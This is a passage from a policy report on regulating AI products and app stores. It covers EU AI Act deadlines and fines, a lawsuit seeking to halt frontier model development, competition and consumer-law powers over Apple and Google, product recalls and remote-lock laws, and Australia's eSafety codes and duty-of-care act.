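| 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Stricter rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants | Suppliers and users of those systems |

Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet the model duties. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026. It can ask a provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model or withdraw it, and can fine a provider that refuses. A withdrawal wouldn't affect copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

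The ban on nudification apps began to apply only days ago, as the Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The amendment behind it took effect in July and also postponed the high-risk rules, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The AI Act reserves its highest fines for banned uses of AI, so a large company could lose 7% of its worldwide revenue. A fine based on revenue is much less of a deterrent to a tiny developer who sells dozens of apps under false names.

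The ban could still help get nudification apps removed from app stores. Anyone who finds one can report it to Apple or Google as illegal content, as Berlin's data protection commissioner did with DeepSeek. The store would find it harder to defend an app that EU law prohibits than one accused of mishandling data. But the ban won't help a reviewer recognize a nudification app disguised as a language tutor.

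### A lawsuit to stop new models

On 12 November 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

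California courts can order a company to stop an unfair practice, but private plaintiffs must normally show that they have lost money or property because of it, which is hard for groups worried mainly about a future catastrophe. The order they want wouldn't switch off the current ChatGPT. Depending on how the court defined "most advanced", it could delay a safer replacement for a model already in use.

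### Competition and consumer law for Apple and Google

The DMA allows fines of up to 10% of a company's annual worldwide revenue, or 20% for repeat violations. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting how app developers told customers about cheaper offers outside the App Store. The fine was less than 0.2% of Apple's annual revenue. Apple appealed but also changed its terms.

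The threat of a fine can also make a company withhold a product, as Apple did with Siri AI for iPhone owners in Europe. The European Commission can't use the Digital Markets Act to make Google improve how Gemini responds to a suicidal teenager, because the act exists to promote competition.

Britain has similar powers. In October 2025 its competition regulator designated Apple and Google as having "strategic market status" in mobile platforms, which covers their operating systems, app stores and browsers. The designation lets the regulator set conduct rules for each company and fine it up to 10% of worldwide revenue for breaking them. It isn't a finding of wrongdoing. The same month, the regulator gave Google the same status in search but left out the Gemini assistant for now. This regime is also about competition, so ministers who want phones to block nude images are planning a separate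 law.

Consumer law comes closer to safety because it covers what stores tell customers and how they take payment. In 2014 Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million, and Google at least $19 million, after the US Federal Trade Commission accused them of billing parents for purchases children made without permission. Those cases concerned the stores' own conduct. When the harm comes from someone else's app, an American store can usually rely on Section 230, a law that protects online platforms from liability for other people's content.

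That protection may not cover the store's commission. In September 2025 a federal judge in California let customers continue parts of their lawsuits against Apple and Google over casino-style apps, reasoning that Section 230 didn't protect the companies' processing of payments. If higher courts agree, the same reasoning could also help people suing over nudify apps, because both stores took a share of those apps' revenue.

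### Recalls, import bans and a mandated switch

In the United States, a company that learns of a serious safety defect in a consumer product must report it promptly to the Consumer Product Safety Commission. The agency usually negotiates a recall, as it did with Samsung over Note 7 phones whose batteries caught fire, but it can also order one after a hearing. It is less clear that the agency could recall an AI teddy bear for telling a child where to find knives, because the danger comes from the bear's words rather than from a physical defect.

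The EU's general product-safety rules, which have applied since December 2024, require safety assessments to take account of a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" where relevant. National authorities can order a dangerous product off the market and have it recalled, but they still depend on owners to respond. In 2017, Germany's network regulator banned My Friend Cayla, a talking doll with an insecure Bluetooth connection, and told parents to destroy the dolls they already had.

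Import rules can force a maker to change one feature. In a patent dispute, the US International Trade Commission banned imports of Apple Watches that measured blood oxygen. In January 2024 Apple disabled the feature on new watches so it could keep selling them, but watches that people already owned kept it. A government could use import rules the same way to require a safeguard on every new AI toy, but it would need another way to reach toys that families already own.

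Smartphone anti-theft laws are the closest precedent for requiring an off switch. California requires phones made from July 2015 onwards and sold in the state to let their owners lock them remotely if they are stolen, and to offer this protection during setup. The owner can reverse the lock. A seller that knowingly breaks the rule faces a penalty of $500 to $2,500 per phone. Apple introduced such a lock in 2013, and officials reported that iPhone thefts fell by 40% in San Francisco and 25% in New York over the following year. Thefts fell before the law applied. The lock probably contributed, but other causes may have too.

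EFF opposed the California bill, warning that other people could misuse the switch. The legislature partly addressed this by requiring the government to follow an existing law on interrupting communications, which generally requires a court order. A similar law for assistants could require an owner-controlled switch with little political risk. A switch that a ministry could operate would be riskier politically, because it would stop an assistant for people who wanted to keep it.

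### How Australia covers the whole chain

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, has one set of codes for AI services, app stores, operating system vendors and device makers. They aim to keep children from pornography, extreme violence and material that encourages self-harm or disordered eating. eSafety's *Overview of the Phase 2 Industry Codes* (2025) sets out the duties:

| Company | Duty | Start |
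|---|---|---|
| AI service or chatbot | Assess the risk that children will generate restricted material. High-risk services must check ages; lower-risk ones can block the material instead | 9 March 2026 |
| App store | Make sure apps have appropriate age ratings | 9 March 2026 |
| App store | Check age before a customer downloads an 18+ app | 9 September 2026 |
| Operating system vendor | Offer child accounts with safety tools on phones and tablets, and keep improving the tools | 9 March 2026 |
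| Maker of another internet device | Offer similar tools that the owner can turn on | 9 March 2026 |

Industry associations wrote the codes, but eSafety could reject them and impose its own standards. In April 2025 it told the associations that their drafts were too weak, and in June it asked them to extend the companion-chatbot rules to messaging and social media services. The resulting codes sensibly require Apple to provide a child account and the chatbot's developer to control what the chatbot writes. Apple was blocking unverified downloads of 18+ apps months before its deadline.

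If a company breaks a code, eSafety can direct it to comply. A company that ignores the direction can face a penalty of up to A$49.5 million, according to eSafety's *Age-Restricted Material Codes* (2026). The regulator can also demand information. In October 2025 it sent notices to four AI companion companies, which could face penalties of up to A$825,000 a day for failing to answer. eSafety reports that some have since improved their age checks.

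eSafety's best-documented success with app stores came under the older codes on illegal material. In August 2025 it formally warned the Portuguese company behind OmeTV, an app that pairs strangers for video chats, because it lacked measures to stop adults contacting children. The regulator then wrote to Apple and Google, telling them that their own code required them to act (eSafety, 2026). Both removed the app, and its developer later suspended all access from Australia, including through the website.

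eSafety used the new codes against a nudify service that Australians visited 50,000 times a month. The provider, based in Argentina, had ignored earlier contact, according to Digital Watch's *Australia’s regulator targets AI-nudify platform over child safety and deepfake risks*. In May 2026 eSafety gave it 14 days to add age checks. eSafety's *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia* reports that the provider withdrew that service and two others, and that the country's seven most-used nudify services have now withdrawn or taken steps to comply.

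Outsiders can't easily check this result, because eSafety keeps the services' names secret to avoid advertising them. eSafety also can't tell from these withdrawals how many users moved to another site. Three services that left in 2025 came back under new owners with age checks, which keep children from using them but don't stop adults from making fake nudes of other people.

Other companies have resisted. eSafety's *Enforcement actions and outcomes* shows that a case against the messaging service Telegram over terrorist material has gone to court. In November the regulator found that an unnamed messaging or gaming service hadn't assessed its risks or supplied its risk profile on request. <br>

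When eSafety opened its Grok investigation in January, it needed a court to ban a service, and it could ask for a ban only after two violations and if the service posed a significant risk to community safety. Its codes on illegal material didn't cover sexual images of adults. Parliament filled part of this gap with the Digital Duty of Care Act, passed on 25 November 2026. Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties* reports that eSafety can now issue removal and blocking notices for apps and sites predominantly designed or used to make fake nudes. Grok probably falls outside that power because most people use it for other things.

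The act also requires online services, including chatbots, to prevent foreseeable harm. Fines can reach 5% of worldwide revenue, up from the A$109 million the government first proposed (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law*). Users can also sue (Stan, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*). During the debate, the lower house added protection for children against chatbots designed to simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence.

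*Digital duty of care for Australia*, a consultation paper from the Australian Department of Infrastructure (May 2026), proposed that the duty also cover app stores, devices and operating systems, in proportion to each company's risk and its opportunity to reduce that risk. The government's September draft delayed two of the bill's schedules by 12 months, so some duties may not apply until late 2027.

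The US ambassador, David Brat, argued that vaguely defined harms and large fines would push platforms to censor lawful speech. Australia's opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal the act if he wins the 2028 election. Their concern is strongest where the law defines "harm" loosely, because a company facing a huge fine may block any conversation that looks risky. The narrower codes give companies less reason to block too much, since they name the material children shouldn't see.

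### Why some companies are easier to reach

A government can affect nearly every phone by dealing with Apple and Google. Both have staff, revenue and customers in most large markets, so they have much to lose by ignoring a regulator. OmeTV's developer was in Portugal, but two letters to the app stores cut off its main route to new Australian users.

A small foreign developer may still comply if it wants to keep its customers or its place in search results. eSafety had threatened to have search engines delist the Argentine provider's site. Such threats don't work on someone who publishes an open-weight model anonymously and earns nothing from it. A regulator can instead go to the sites that host models. After eSafety contacted Hugging Face, the company changed its terms to require users to take steps against child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material. Hugging Face can remove a model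 if its uploader refuses, but it can't delete copies people have already downloaded.

Informal pressure can work faster than any of these laws, as it did with ICEBlock. But a formal order identifies the rule the company has broken, and the company can challenge the order in court. After an informal request, the company may comply quietly, and the developer or users may not know whom to sue.

American courts offer some protection. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials can't coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. The same year, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, it rejected a case about government pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that officials were likely to cause them future harm. An app developer may face the same difficulty, since Apple can say that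 it removed the app under its own rules.
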